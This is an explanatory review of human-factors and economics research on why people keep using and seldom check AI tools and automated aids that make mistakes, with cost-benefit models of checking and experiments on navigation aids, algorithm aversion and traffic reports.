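# Why people keep relying on AI tools they know to be unreliable

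## What reliance, trust and checking mean

People often keep using a tool after they have caught it making mistakes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this since at least the 1980s, first with autopilots and automatic controllers in industrial plants, and later with route guidance, search engines and chatbots. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, makes mistakes at least sometimes. Some 63% of the sample used it, if only rarely, and users were about as likely as non-users to think it often makes mistakes.

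Suppose a driver's navigation app sent her the wrong way yesterday, and this morning she opens it again. Saying that she has got over the mistake could mean that she is using the app again, that she has also gone back to following its directions without checking the road signs, or that she would once more say she trusts it. One can be true without the others. She might open the app because she doesn't know the way, but read every sign as she goes and tell her passenger that the app is hopeless. A researcher would then report a full recovery after counting how often she opened the app, but none after giving her a questionnaire about trust.

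### The basic terms

The examples below all concern this driver.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | The share of a tool's outputs that are correct on the tasks in question | On her commute the app picks a passable route on 19 mornings out of 20. |
| Use | Turning to the tool for a task, whatever one then does with its output | She opens the app before setting off. |
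| Acceptance | Acting on a particular output without correcting it | The app shows a left turn and she turns left. |
| Reliance | Behaviour that lets the tool's output shape what one does; it covers both use and acceptance | She takes a road that she would not have chosen herself. |
| Trust | The attitude that the tool will help one reach one's goal under uncertainty | She gives the app seven out of ten in a survey. |
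| Checking | Any effort to find out whether an output is right before acting on it | She reads the road sign before she turns. |
| Checking cost | The time, effort or money that checking one output takes | Reading a sign takes two seconds, and pulling over to study a map takes five minutes. |
| Overreliance | Accepting outputs that are wrong, or relying more than the tool's reliability warrants | She follows the app into a road that closed last month. |
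| Underreliance | Rejecting outputs that are right, or avoiding a tool that would do better than oneself | She ignores a correct warning and sits in a traffic jam. |
| Calibration | The match between how much people rely on a tool, or how confident it sounds, and how often it is right | She reads every sign in the district where the app often errs, and few elsewhere. |

The driver must decide whether to use the app at all and whether to check a given instruction. Drzakowski (2005) studied both decisions in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*. In a simulated airport security task, 253 undergraduates searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and could switch on an automatic screener to help. They could err by leaving the screener off when it would have helped, or by switching it on and then failing to watch for its errors. Participants'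 trust in the screener and liking for it had significant effects on both decisions, while confidence in their own ability had no significant effect on either.

A person can check an answer and then accept it, as a driver does who reads the road sign, finds that the app is right and turns. Records of behaviour often obscure this. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations, using a language model to label what the user wrote after each answer. They counted a request for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") as checking, disputing or correcting the answer as challenging, and simply carrying on as accepting. Of the replies to a claim or recommendation that could be right or wrong, 28.7% checked or challenged it. The rest counted as accepting, but some of those users may have looked the answer up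 in another window, which the logs do not record, so the share of answers that people checked by some means could be a good deal higher. The checks that do appear in the logs can be weak, because "Are you sure?" only sends the user back to the system that made the claim.

Surveys suggest more checking than the logs do. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a relevant answer about checking, 75% said they check generative AI's results at least some of the time. This is consistent with the logs, because someone who checks only one answer in ten can truthfully say the same. About a quarter of the 890 described comparing the output with other sources, such as a search engine or a website. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or conflicts with what they already know, which will miss any error that looks plausible. One respondent explained not checking by saying,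 "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people take advice from AI systems. They treat overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. The definition of appropriate reliance they adopt requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. A high rate of agreement with the tool is not evidence that people can do this. A driver who always follows a navigation app that is right nine times in ten will make about nine good turns for every bad one. That may well be better than her own guesses, but it doesn't show that she can spot the bad turns.

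Whether she has relied too much depends on the standard. If the standard is how many wrong outputs she accepted, she has, because she accepted one. But if every check would have taken her more time and effort than the one wrong turn did, her habit of not checking may still have been appropriate for the tool. An experimenter who knows which pieces of advice are wrong can apply the first standard. Applying the second requires knowing how much time and effort checks and errors take, which is much harder to find out outside the laboratory.

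### Trust as the older explanation

Early researchers explained reliance mainly through trust. In the 1980s Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in machines grows in stages, much as psychologists had described for romantic relationships. A person first finds the machine's behaviour predictable, then comes to see it as dependable, and finally has a general faith in it. In this "hierarchical stage model", trust grows and broadens as the machine repeatedly performs well, and is lost when it fails.

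Muir later tested her ideas with Neville Moray in experiments where operators ran a simulated industrial plant and could leave parts of it to automatic control. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even if it didn't harm the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component also spread to other functions of that component, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation they trusted and took over by hand where they distrusted it. They also monitored automation less the more they trusted it, so in these experiments trust was related to both of the driver's decisions.

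The order of the stages has less support. In Muir and Moray's own data, faith came first and predictability last, the reverse of what Muir had predicted. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that dependability was the best predictor of overall trust throughout. One way to reconcile these findings is to drop the idea of fixed stages and assume that the order depends on what information reaches the user first. For example, someone who has read what a machine is for but has never seen it run can only go on its stated purpose, and evidence about its performance comes later.

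By the 1990s the field also had names for the two ways reliance goes wrong. In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and noted that it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Pilots misuse an autopilot, for example, when they fail to step in as it crashes their aircraft. Parasuraman and Riley called the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse", and said false alarms commonly cause it. Paper-mill operators who reject automatic controllers that would have helped them are an example. A further term, "abuse", covers designers and managers who automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result.

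False alarms cause so much disuse partly because designers often overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, and an alarm always sounds for the fault but also sounds in 5% of the healthy cases. Over 1,000 cases the alarm is right about 950 times, which makes it 95% reliable. But it sounds about 51 times, only once for a real fault, so an operator who hears it has roughly a 2% chance of finding anything wrong. Its overall reliability is high because it is silent in most cases and always right when silent. An operator who learns from experience to ignore the alarm has drawn a fair conclusion, but will probably miss the real fault when it occurs.

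*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most developed version of the older account. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People form beliefs about a tool from experience and hearsay. Those beliefs shape their trust, which influences whether they intend to rely on the tool, and they may or may not act on that intention. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the tool and confidence in one's own ability also affect this process. Lee and See therefore say that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller completely but have no time to switch it on.

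Drivers' reliance on a navigation aid can depend on how confident they are in finding their own way. Lee and See cite an experiment in which a vehicle navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. The errors gave both groups reason to doubt the aid, but the drivers who knew the streets could use their own knowledge instead.

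Lee and See also describe what makes trust well placed. One requirement is calibration, a term they apply to trust rather than to reliance, which is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that is roughly right on average can still be too coarse, as when a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. People can also judge a whole system when they should judge a part of it. The driver who gives her app seven out of ten may be right overall but not know that its maps are good and its reports of road closures are poor, so her rating does little to help her decide which instruction to check.

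### Why continued use is a puzzle

People sometimes abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, and experiments on algorithm aversion have found that they do so even when it does better than the alternative. But people often keep using a tool after seeing its errors, which we wouldn't expect if trust governed reliance and errors destroyed trust.

People's continued reliance on unreliable tools is partly less puzzling because trust can recover. In the studies that Lee and See review, trust fell after a passing fault and then gradually recovered. It fell further under a permanent fault, but only until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error. After a single fault, trust recovers along a roughly exponential curve. If the fault lowers trust by *D*, the remaining loss after time *t* is *D*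 × e^(−*t*/*τ*), where the constant *τ* sets how quickly the person's trust recovers. With a *τ* of one day, the driver would regain nearly two thirds of her lost trust after a day. An equation of this general type accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance in one set of experiments, so it is a plausible explanation for why people come back.

Trust may also be a result of reliance rather than its cause. Someone who stops using a tool has little chance to see it work and so can go on distrusting it, while someone who keeps using it, for whatever reason, repeatedly sees it succeed. The driver's trust may have returned because she kept using the app, in which case it can't explain why she went back to it.

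The harder cases are people who keep using a tool they don't trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science while they compared explanations written by people with explanations generated by AI. The students distrusted AI but used it constantly, partly because they feared looking incompetent in front of the teaching assistants they did trust. One called AI "terrible at math" and also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight volunteers' accounts of their own habits can't establish how common this combination is, but they show that it exists and that people may turn to a chatbot for reasons other than its accuracy. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, go further and argue that Muir's model does not fit chatbots, because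 the daily users they interviewed weighed errors against a feeling of being able to do more.

How much it matters for safety that people keep using a tool they distrust depends on whether they check its answers. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation most when they trusted it least. If that carries over to chatbots, distrustful users who keep using them will at least check more. A user who distrusts the tool but accepts its answers anyway is exposed to every error it makes. Theoretical work on costs and benefits bears on which of these patterns is usual, and so do several kinds of evidence. Controlled experiments and tests on live systems can show what people do after an error, interviews and surveys collect their reasons, and records of accidents and court cases show the harm a missed error can cause.

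## When using a tool that errs is worth it, and when checking it is

A person can distrust a tool and still have good reason to use it, if its correct answers are useful enough and its wrong ones do little harm. Whether to check a particular answer is a separate decision, which also depends on how much effort the check takes and how likely it is to find an error.

### The value of using and of checking

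Let *r* be the tool's reliability, *V* the value of a correct output compared with doing without the tool, and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one. Someone who never checks gains *V* in a fraction *r* of cases and loses *L* in the rest, so each use is worth on average

*rV* − (1 − *r*)*L*

A check costs *c* and catches an error, if there is one, with probability *d*. It saves *L* only when the output is wrong and the check catches it, so checking is worthwhile when

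(1 − *r*)*dL* > *c*

This assumes that a person who catches an error just drops the answer, and that checks never reject a correct one.

Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot about her company's contracts. A correct answer saves her 30 minutes, and acting on a wrong one loses her 60. Checking an answer takes 5 minutes and catches 70% of errors. The table shows her average gain per question in minutes.

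| Reliability | Gain without checking | Gain with checking | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | −24.0 | −3.8 | Do without the chatbot |
| 0.50 | −15.0 | 1.0 | Use it and check |
| 0.80 | 12.0 | 15.4 | Use it and check |
| 0.90 | 21.0 | 20.2 | Use it without checking |
| 0.98 | 28.2 | 24.0 | Use it without checking |

At a reliability of 0.8, a check saves her 8.4 minutes on average and takes 5. At 0.9 it saves only 4.2, so she is better off not checking. At 0.98, checking would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer set her back more than about 357 minutes, or nearly six hours. A chatbot that is wrong half the time is still barely worth using if she checks every answer, so people who keep using a very unreliable tool aren't necessarily making a mistake.

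She can use the same figures to decide how to react to an error. Suppose 18 of the chatbot's first 20 answers were right, so she estimates its reliability at 0.9. If the next answer is wrong, her estimate falls to 18 out of 21, or about 0.86. On average, using the chatbot unchecked would still save her 17 minutes a question, but checking an answer would now save 6 minutes and take 5. She should therefore keep using it and start checking its answers.

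As a tool improves, each check is worth less, though each remaining error may do as much harm as before. In this example, checking stops being worthwhile at a reliability of about 0.88. Just below that point, she checks every answer and acts on a wrong one 3.6% of the time. At 0.90, she checks nothing and acts on a wrong answer 10% of the time, nearly three times as often. She is still better off, because she saves five minutes on every question.

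The jump is so large because a check here always takes five minutes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets the worker choose how long to look. In the main example, a worker takes an average of five minutes to find an error that is there, ten minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to deal with it if it slips through. The worker should keep looking until the chance that an error remains in the draft falls to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes if the tool errs 10% of the time, and less than a minute if it errs 1% of the time. The finished draft is equally likely to contain an error in both cases, so the better tool saves time without improving accuracy. Accuracy improves only once the tool errs less than 0.85% of the time, when checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption that people find errors by a kind of random search, but whether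 checks work that way or take a fixed time, a more reliable tool gives users less reason to check.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

People rarely know *r* for the task at hand. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students were about to search 200 pictures for a camouflaged soldier with help from a computer or another person. Even after researchers told them that the helper was not perfect, the students expected the computer to make only about 14 errors, compared with 46 for the person. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites similar evidence that people overestimate what language models know.

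Even a correct average can mislead. Suppose the office worker's chatbot is right 98% of the time on four fifths of her questions and 58% of the time on the rest. It is right 90% of the time overall, so she doesn't check. But on the harder questions, a check would save her nearly 18 minutes on average. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks a fairly unreliable tool errs a tenth as often as it does appears to save 12 minutes a task, but loses more than 33 minutes once the time lost to extra errors is counted. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about seven minutes, so a user who is unsure of *r* should lean towards checking.

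Users can also overrate *V*. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks with early-2025 AI tools. Lijo notes that the developers misjudged the effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Those tools are now well out of date, but the study shows that even experienced professionals can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

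*L* is often harder to know than *V*, because the loss comes later. Lijo reanalyses an experiment that gave business consultants a task chosen because OpenAI's GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but gave about 25 more wrong answers per hundred. GPT-4 was therefore worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. A consultant notices the time saved immediately, but may never hear how a wrong answer affected the client.

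Sometimes the user bears only part of the loss, or none of it. If an employer bears half the cost of the office worker's errors, a check at a reliability of 0.8 saves her only 4.2 minutes and she will stop checking, though it still saves the two of them 8.4 minutes together. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict with a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. In the model, tiny differences in how well workers spot errors can lead one to check carefully and another not to check at all. The employer can end up worse off than before AI arrived, even if its workers judge the AI correctly and reason without bias.

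### A sensible trade-off

People may rely on unreliable tools because they weigh the effort of doing a task or verifying the AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, and accept the answer when the effort isn't worth it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describing overreliance as a strategic choice and "not an inevitability of cognition". Their account predicts that people will check more when errors have worse consequences or checking takes less effort, and experiments that make checking easier mostly test the second part. One interviewee in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) described behaving this way, using AI drafts unchanged for minor work but comparing specialised answers with academic sources when accuracy mattered.

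This can be roughly true even if people don't do any arithmetic. Vasconcelos and colleagues draw on research on satisficing, which means putting in only enough effort to get an acceptable result. A satisficer who finds that unchecked answers are usually good enough will stop checking, and may not reconsider when the stakes rise.

The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989, holds that people's intention to adopt a system depends on how useful and how easy to use they think it is, as *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) summarises it. Errors matter in this model only if they make the tool seem less useful or harder to use. The model can therefore explain why someone keeps using a tool after catching its mistakes, but not whether they would check its next answer. Later versions add trust as a separate factor, which matters most when people are uncertain.

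Economists study the decision to check as a form of rational inattention, an approach that began with Christopher Sims's work on the effort of processing information. A rationally inattentive person decides how much to find out before acting, and stops when learning more would take more effort than it is worth. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) apply this idea in *Human and Machine* to people who get a machine's prediction before deciding. Their model assumes that the machine's information is accurate but sometimes incomplete. In this model, the prediction always makes decisions more accurate overall, though it can increase particular kinds of error, such as false positives. It can also lead people to put in more effort, especially when short of time or attention.

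*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows that AI advice doesn't always improve more complicated decisions overall. In one example, a patient may have a mild condition that treatment helps a little, a severe one that it helps a lot, or one that makes treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor would order tests first. AI advice can make her confident enough to skip them, and her decisions then get worse on average. This can't happen when there are only two possible conditions. The paper measures only the quality of the final decision, not the effort the doctor saves, so skipping the tests may be reasonable for her and still bad for the patient.

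Worse decisions with AI therefore don't by themselves refute the trade-off explanation. Nor does accepting some wrong answers, because even the best possible policy will sometimes do so. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and calculates how often that decision-maker would side with the AI when it disagrees with the human. Without such a benchmark, the explanation is too easy to defend, because almost any failure to check can be justified by assuming that the user found checking tiresome enough.

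### Complacency and mental shortcuts

Another explanation is that people don't weigh whether checking is worthwhile when they accept an answer. Psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Automation complacency is a related failing in people who monitor a system, which an earlier researcher described as "a low index of suspicion". On this view, whether people check depends on how the system presents its answers and how consistently it performs, and only weakly on the stakes.

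Dzindolet and colleagues found some support for this in the soldier-spotting task. When people saw the computer's verdict before answering, they erred in 27% of the cases where it was wrong and 13% of those where it was right. They were more likely to follow a wrong verdict than to overrule a right one, whether the computer was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. In related experiments, people saw the verdict only after answering, then chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or the computer's. Of those who knew that the computer had done far better, 81% still chose their own. Reliance seemed to depend more on when people saw the verdict than on how accurate the computer was. But this compares separate experiments in which people made different kinds of choice, and Dzindolet and colleagues call the evidence indirect.

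Complacency can be hard to tell from a sensible trade-off. In flight simulations that Dzindolet and colleagues review, people monitored an automated system poorly when its reliability stayed constant, whether it was right 88% or 56% of the time, and better when its reliability kept changing. However, they were complacent only when they also had two other tasks to do by hand, and monitoring the system more closely would have taken attention from those tasks. Similarly, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that some people who trusted chatbots accepted answers unchecked even when they had fact-checking tools available. That could be a mental shortcut, but using the tools would also have taken time.

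### Learning without feedback

People may also rely on a tool too much because they have no way to find out how often it errs. A driver soon learns that her navigation app has sent her down a closed road, but someone who asks a chatbot about medieval history may never learn that the answer was wrong. In Biswas (2026), *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated users find out whether an AI system's answers are right only when they check them, and otherwise get a vaguer and more favourable impression. A user who starts out too trusting checks little, so she rarely sees evidence that she is wrong to trust it so much. In some simulations, users also became more willing to accept answers unchecked when they saw others do so, and a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. The simulations show that overreliance can grow in this way, but not how often it does.

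A check also improves the user's estimate of *r*, which helps with every later decision. The formula for checking leaves out this benefit because it counts only the error that a check might catch in the current answer. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) make fewer errors, occasional checks matter less for catching errors and more for keeping the user's trust at the right level. Learning that a tool is good enough to leave unchecked can take a long time. In Lijo's example, a user would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the tool errs less than 0.85% of the time.

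People who are kept from learning how well a tool performs can also stay undecided about a good one. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan model a person supervising a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor may never work out whether the machine is better than she is, and keep using it while regularly overruling it. She may also come to believe, wrongly, that it is better.

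If this explanation is right, a tool's error rate should affect how much people rely on it mainly when they are told the correct answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted to how helpful an AI adviser was only when the experimenters told them the right answers. Without this feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. This is good evidence that missing feedback can cause overreliance, but it doesn't explain why people keep using tools whose errors they have noticed.

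### A feeling of being more capable

Beacock and colleagues offer an explanation for those people, which is that chatbots make them feel more able to shape their own lives, and that this feeling outweighs even costly errors. One could treat it as just another part of *V*. But someone who feels more capable may feel so whether or not a particular answer is right, and the benefit then belongs in the formula as a separate amount, *A*, that every use brings:

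*rV* − (1 − *r*)*L* + *A*

If *A* is large, the tool is worth using even when *r* is low, so errors have little effect on use. But *A* doesn't appear in the formula for checking, because the user gets it whether or not she checks. A strong feeling of capability would therefore give her a reason to keep using the tool, but not to accept its answers unchecked. If heavy users also stop checking, the cause must be something else, such as complacency or the belief that the tool rarely errs.

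### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations may be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions about what would change people's behaviour.

| Explanation | The tool saves more time but errs as often | A wrong answer costs the user more | The user soon learns the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible trade-off | More use and no less checking | More checking or less use | Little change, unless the user had misjudged the tool |
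| Complacency or mental shortcut | Little change in checking | Little change in checking | Little change while the tool usually works |
| Blocked learning | More use, but the same mistaken view of its reliability | More checking only by users who suspect errors | Use and checking move towards what its reliability warrants |
| Feeling more capable | More use only if users feel more capable | Little change in use | Little change in use |

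The most useful experiment would vary the tool's benefit while keeping its error rate fixed. Researchers could give everyone a tool that is right 80% of the time, and vary the task so that a correct answer saves some people 10 minutes and others 30. If the other figures are the same as the office worker's, the tool isn't worth using for the 10-minute group, even with checks, but it saves the 30-minute group about 15 minutes a question overall. If people make a sensible trade-off, the 30-minute group should use the tool far more. They shouldn't check it less, because the benefit, *V*, doesn't appear in the formula for checking. If people can correct the errors they catch and still get the benefit, a larger *V* is a reason to check more. So if people check less when the tool saves them more time, the benefit is making them careless. The researchers would need to record use and checking separately,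 and assign some people to use the tool, since those who choose to use it may differ between the groups. They could also ask people how capable they feel, to see whether use depends on that feeling or on the minutes saved.

Several experiments have instead varied what is at stake for the user. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 114 people solve difficult mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI, for a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents per correct maze. The AI erred equally often at both bonus levels, but people accepted fewer of its wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. This supports the trade-off explanation of why people check. The experiment can't test the explanation of why they use the tool, because the suggestions appeared even if people didn't want them, and the larger bonus raised the value of a right answer whether or not it came from the AI.

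Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease with an AI system that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Those who could earn a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening took longer to decide but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses than the others did. If they couldn't tell good advice from bad (*d* close to zero), that would explain why the extra effort didn't help, but not why they did worse. Johnson suggests that pressure led unsure people to defer to the AI. The study was small and tied the bonus to overall accuracy, so it is weaker evidence than a study that paid for each decision would be.

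In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), 812 people answered six questions about small details in films, and some could choose to consult an AI system that was nearly always wrong. When each right answer earned ten cents and each wrong one lost ten, people asked for advice on 4.9 questions on average, compared with 5.4 when no money was at stake. They were also right more often, 17% of the time instead of 10%. Both changes are consistent with a sensible trade-off, but they are small. Answering paid only for someone with a better than even chance of being right, yet people with access to the AI said "I don't know" just 2% of the time, and their average confidence was nearly twice that of people without it. They seem to have responded sensibly to the money while greatly overestimating *r*, as one would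 expect if people make a trade-off but have learned too little about the tool to make it well.

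## Experiments with decision aids and route guidance that make mistakes

Researchers studied how people respond to faulty tools long before chatbots existed, with seemingly conflicting results. In some experiments, people abandoned an aid after seeing it make mistakes, even though it performed better than they did. In others, people kept consulting a tool that was wrong nearly a quarter of the time. The results differ partly because only some of the tools could give people information they couldn't get otherwise. The experiments also differed in whether people could see the tool get things right again after a mistake.

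### Errors that drive people away

In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of the land around Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was there. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable aid. Those who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

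Moes and colleagues reported a related experiment in 1999, in which students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. The aid made half as many errors as the students did, yet 67% of them chose to ignore it. They had already searched the picture by then, so using the aid could improve their accuracy but could not save them effort.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 people. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and used details from real applications to predict how business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants began with 15 practice students, and after each one they saw the right answer next to their own prediction, the model's or both. A control group skipped this step. Everyone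 then chose whether their pay for another ten students would depend on the model's predictions or their own. Each prediction within five percentiles of the right answer earned them a dollar.

The model was the better bet in every study. But in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had watched it make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of people who had watched both the model and the human, 83% of whom had seen the model do better. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model, while the two groups were about equally confident in their own predictions. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant,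 rather than between the model and themselves.

The model's predictions in the first study earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so only about 18% were close enough to count, compared with 14% of the participants' own. Someone who had expected a sophisticated model to be right most of the time learned from its results that this one was not. The mistake was to prefer a human forecaster who was even less accurate. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's results.

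The effect was much weaker in two of the other studies, where people ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's. The correlation between having watched both forecasters and rejecting the model was about 0.38 in the first study, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies. People may pay some attention to how much better a tool is than they are. However, the airline studies also recruited online instead of in a university laboratory, which could account for the difference.

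These results are weak evidence about tools that save effort, because participants had to make all ten predictions themselves even if they bet on the model. They also couldn't look at the model's predictions one at a time and reject the bad ones, as someone using a navigation app or a chatbot can.

Later experiments suggest that people don't dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people moved their estimates towards advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears a suggestion of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half. In six experiments, people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with algorithm aversion, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who hadn't yet watched the model were more confident in it than in themselves.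 Seeing an algorithm make errors seems to put people off it.

One reason may be that people expect an algorithm to repeat its mistakes. In seven studies with analysis plans registered in advance, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from their errors. Drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn could reduce the aversion. The assumption is correct for a fixed formula such as the admissions model, but wrong for a navigation service that updates its maps after drivers report a closed road.

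People also underuse aids without suddenly losing trust in them. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people tried to tell whether a signal was present, with and without an automated aid. Their accuracy with the aid always fell short of what the best possible strategy for using it would have achieved, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The aid had most to offer in these conditions, but people did not increase their reliance on it enough. This counts against the theory that people make a sensible trade-off, though they may not have realised how good the aid was.

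### Trust, self-confidence and recovery

An experiment that ends soon after people see a tool make errors can't show whether they would have returned to it later. Dietvorst and colleagues had people make a single choice for all the remaining predictions, and gave them no feedback on the model during those predictions. John Lee and Neville Moray followed operators over time as they ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could switch between automatic and manual control. Lee and Moray reported in 1992 that trust in the automation fell after faults and then recovered.

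Their 1994 study added the operators' confidence in their own ability. Operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when they trusted themselves more. Suppose an operator rates her trust in the automation at 70 out of 100 and her confidence in manual control at 60. If a fault lowers her trust to 50, she will take over by hand. A colleague whose trust also falls from 70 to 50, but whose self-confidence is only 40, will leave the automation on.

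This rule helps explain some continued use of unreliable tools, because someone with little confidence in the alternative can lose a lot of trust in the tool before switching. It also implies that people can stop using a tool that hasn't gotten worse if they become more confident that they can manage alone.

### Paying for imperfect traffic reports

Drivers in an unfamiliar traffic jam are often in the second operator's position because they can't see the roads ahead. In *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems*, Kantowitz, Lee and Becker (1998) used a simulator to test how 48 licensed drivers responded to faulty information. The drivers were aged from 18 to over 75, and all knew Seattle. One screen showed video of real streets as if through a windscreen, and another showed a map on which drivers chose their route. They had to get from downtown Seattle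 to a shopping mall across Lake Washington as quickly as possible at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon.

The map divided the roads into 26 stretches, or links, which together made 29 possible routes. A driver could pay ten cents for a report on whether traffic on a link was light or heavy. Drivers started each trip with a potential bonus of $20. Taking a link that wasn't on the fastest route cost them about $1.50, and entering heavy traffic halved the remaining bonus. Everyone made four trips. The available traffic reports were all accurate on the first two trips, but only 20 of the 26 (77%) were accurate on the last two.

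| Trip | Accuracy of reports | Average spending on reports | Average trust, 0 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | $0.65 | 78.5 |
| 2 | 100% | $0.86 | 83.9 |
| 3 | 77% | $0.81 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 77% | $0.77 | 78.8 |

Drivers spent about 76 cents a trip on perfect information and 79 cents on information that was 77% accurate. The accurate trips always came first, and spending rose by 21 cents between the first trip and the second, perhaps because drivers were still learning to use the system. It then fell by nine cents from the second trip to the fourth. The errors may therefore have led drivers to buy about one fewer report per trip, even though they spent slightly more on average when the information was less accurate.

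The reports were also very cheap, at 10 cents each. A driver with $16 of her bonus left would lose $8 by entering a traffic jam, so a report was worth buying if it had better than a one in 80 chance of keeping her out of one. Even much less accurate reports could have been worth the price. Kantowitz and colleagues suggest that the low price may be why drivers' purchases had so little to do with their trust. Drivers also received only the highest of their four bonuses, so anyone who knew this and had already done well had less reason to be careful on later trips.

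It isn't clear that drivers were right to keep buying the reports. Only three of the 26 links had heavy traffic, so someone who assumed every link was clear would have been right about 23 of them, or 88%. The 77% accurate reports were useful only if they helped drivers avoid some of the three congested links. Younger drivers' average penalties rose from $8.48 a trip with accurate reports to $12.37 with inaccurate ones, and older drivers' rose from $10.86 to $11.92. No group drove without reports, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the inaccurate ones still helped.

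Drivers also didn't go back to their own plans when the system failed. Before starting, each had marked a preferred route on a paper map. About 51% of the road links they took matched that route on trips with accurate information, compared with only about 32% on trips with inaccurate information. This may be because the simulator didn't let them turn round, so drivers who left their planned route because of a false report couldn't easily rejoin it.

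Drivers rated their trust after every link. On the 77% trips, trust averaged about 81 after an accurate report, but only about 62 after a report of light traffic on a road that was jammed. A false report of heavy traffic had less effect, leaving trust at about 82 among younger drivers and lowering it to 72 among older drivers. Later accurate reports tended to restore lost trust.

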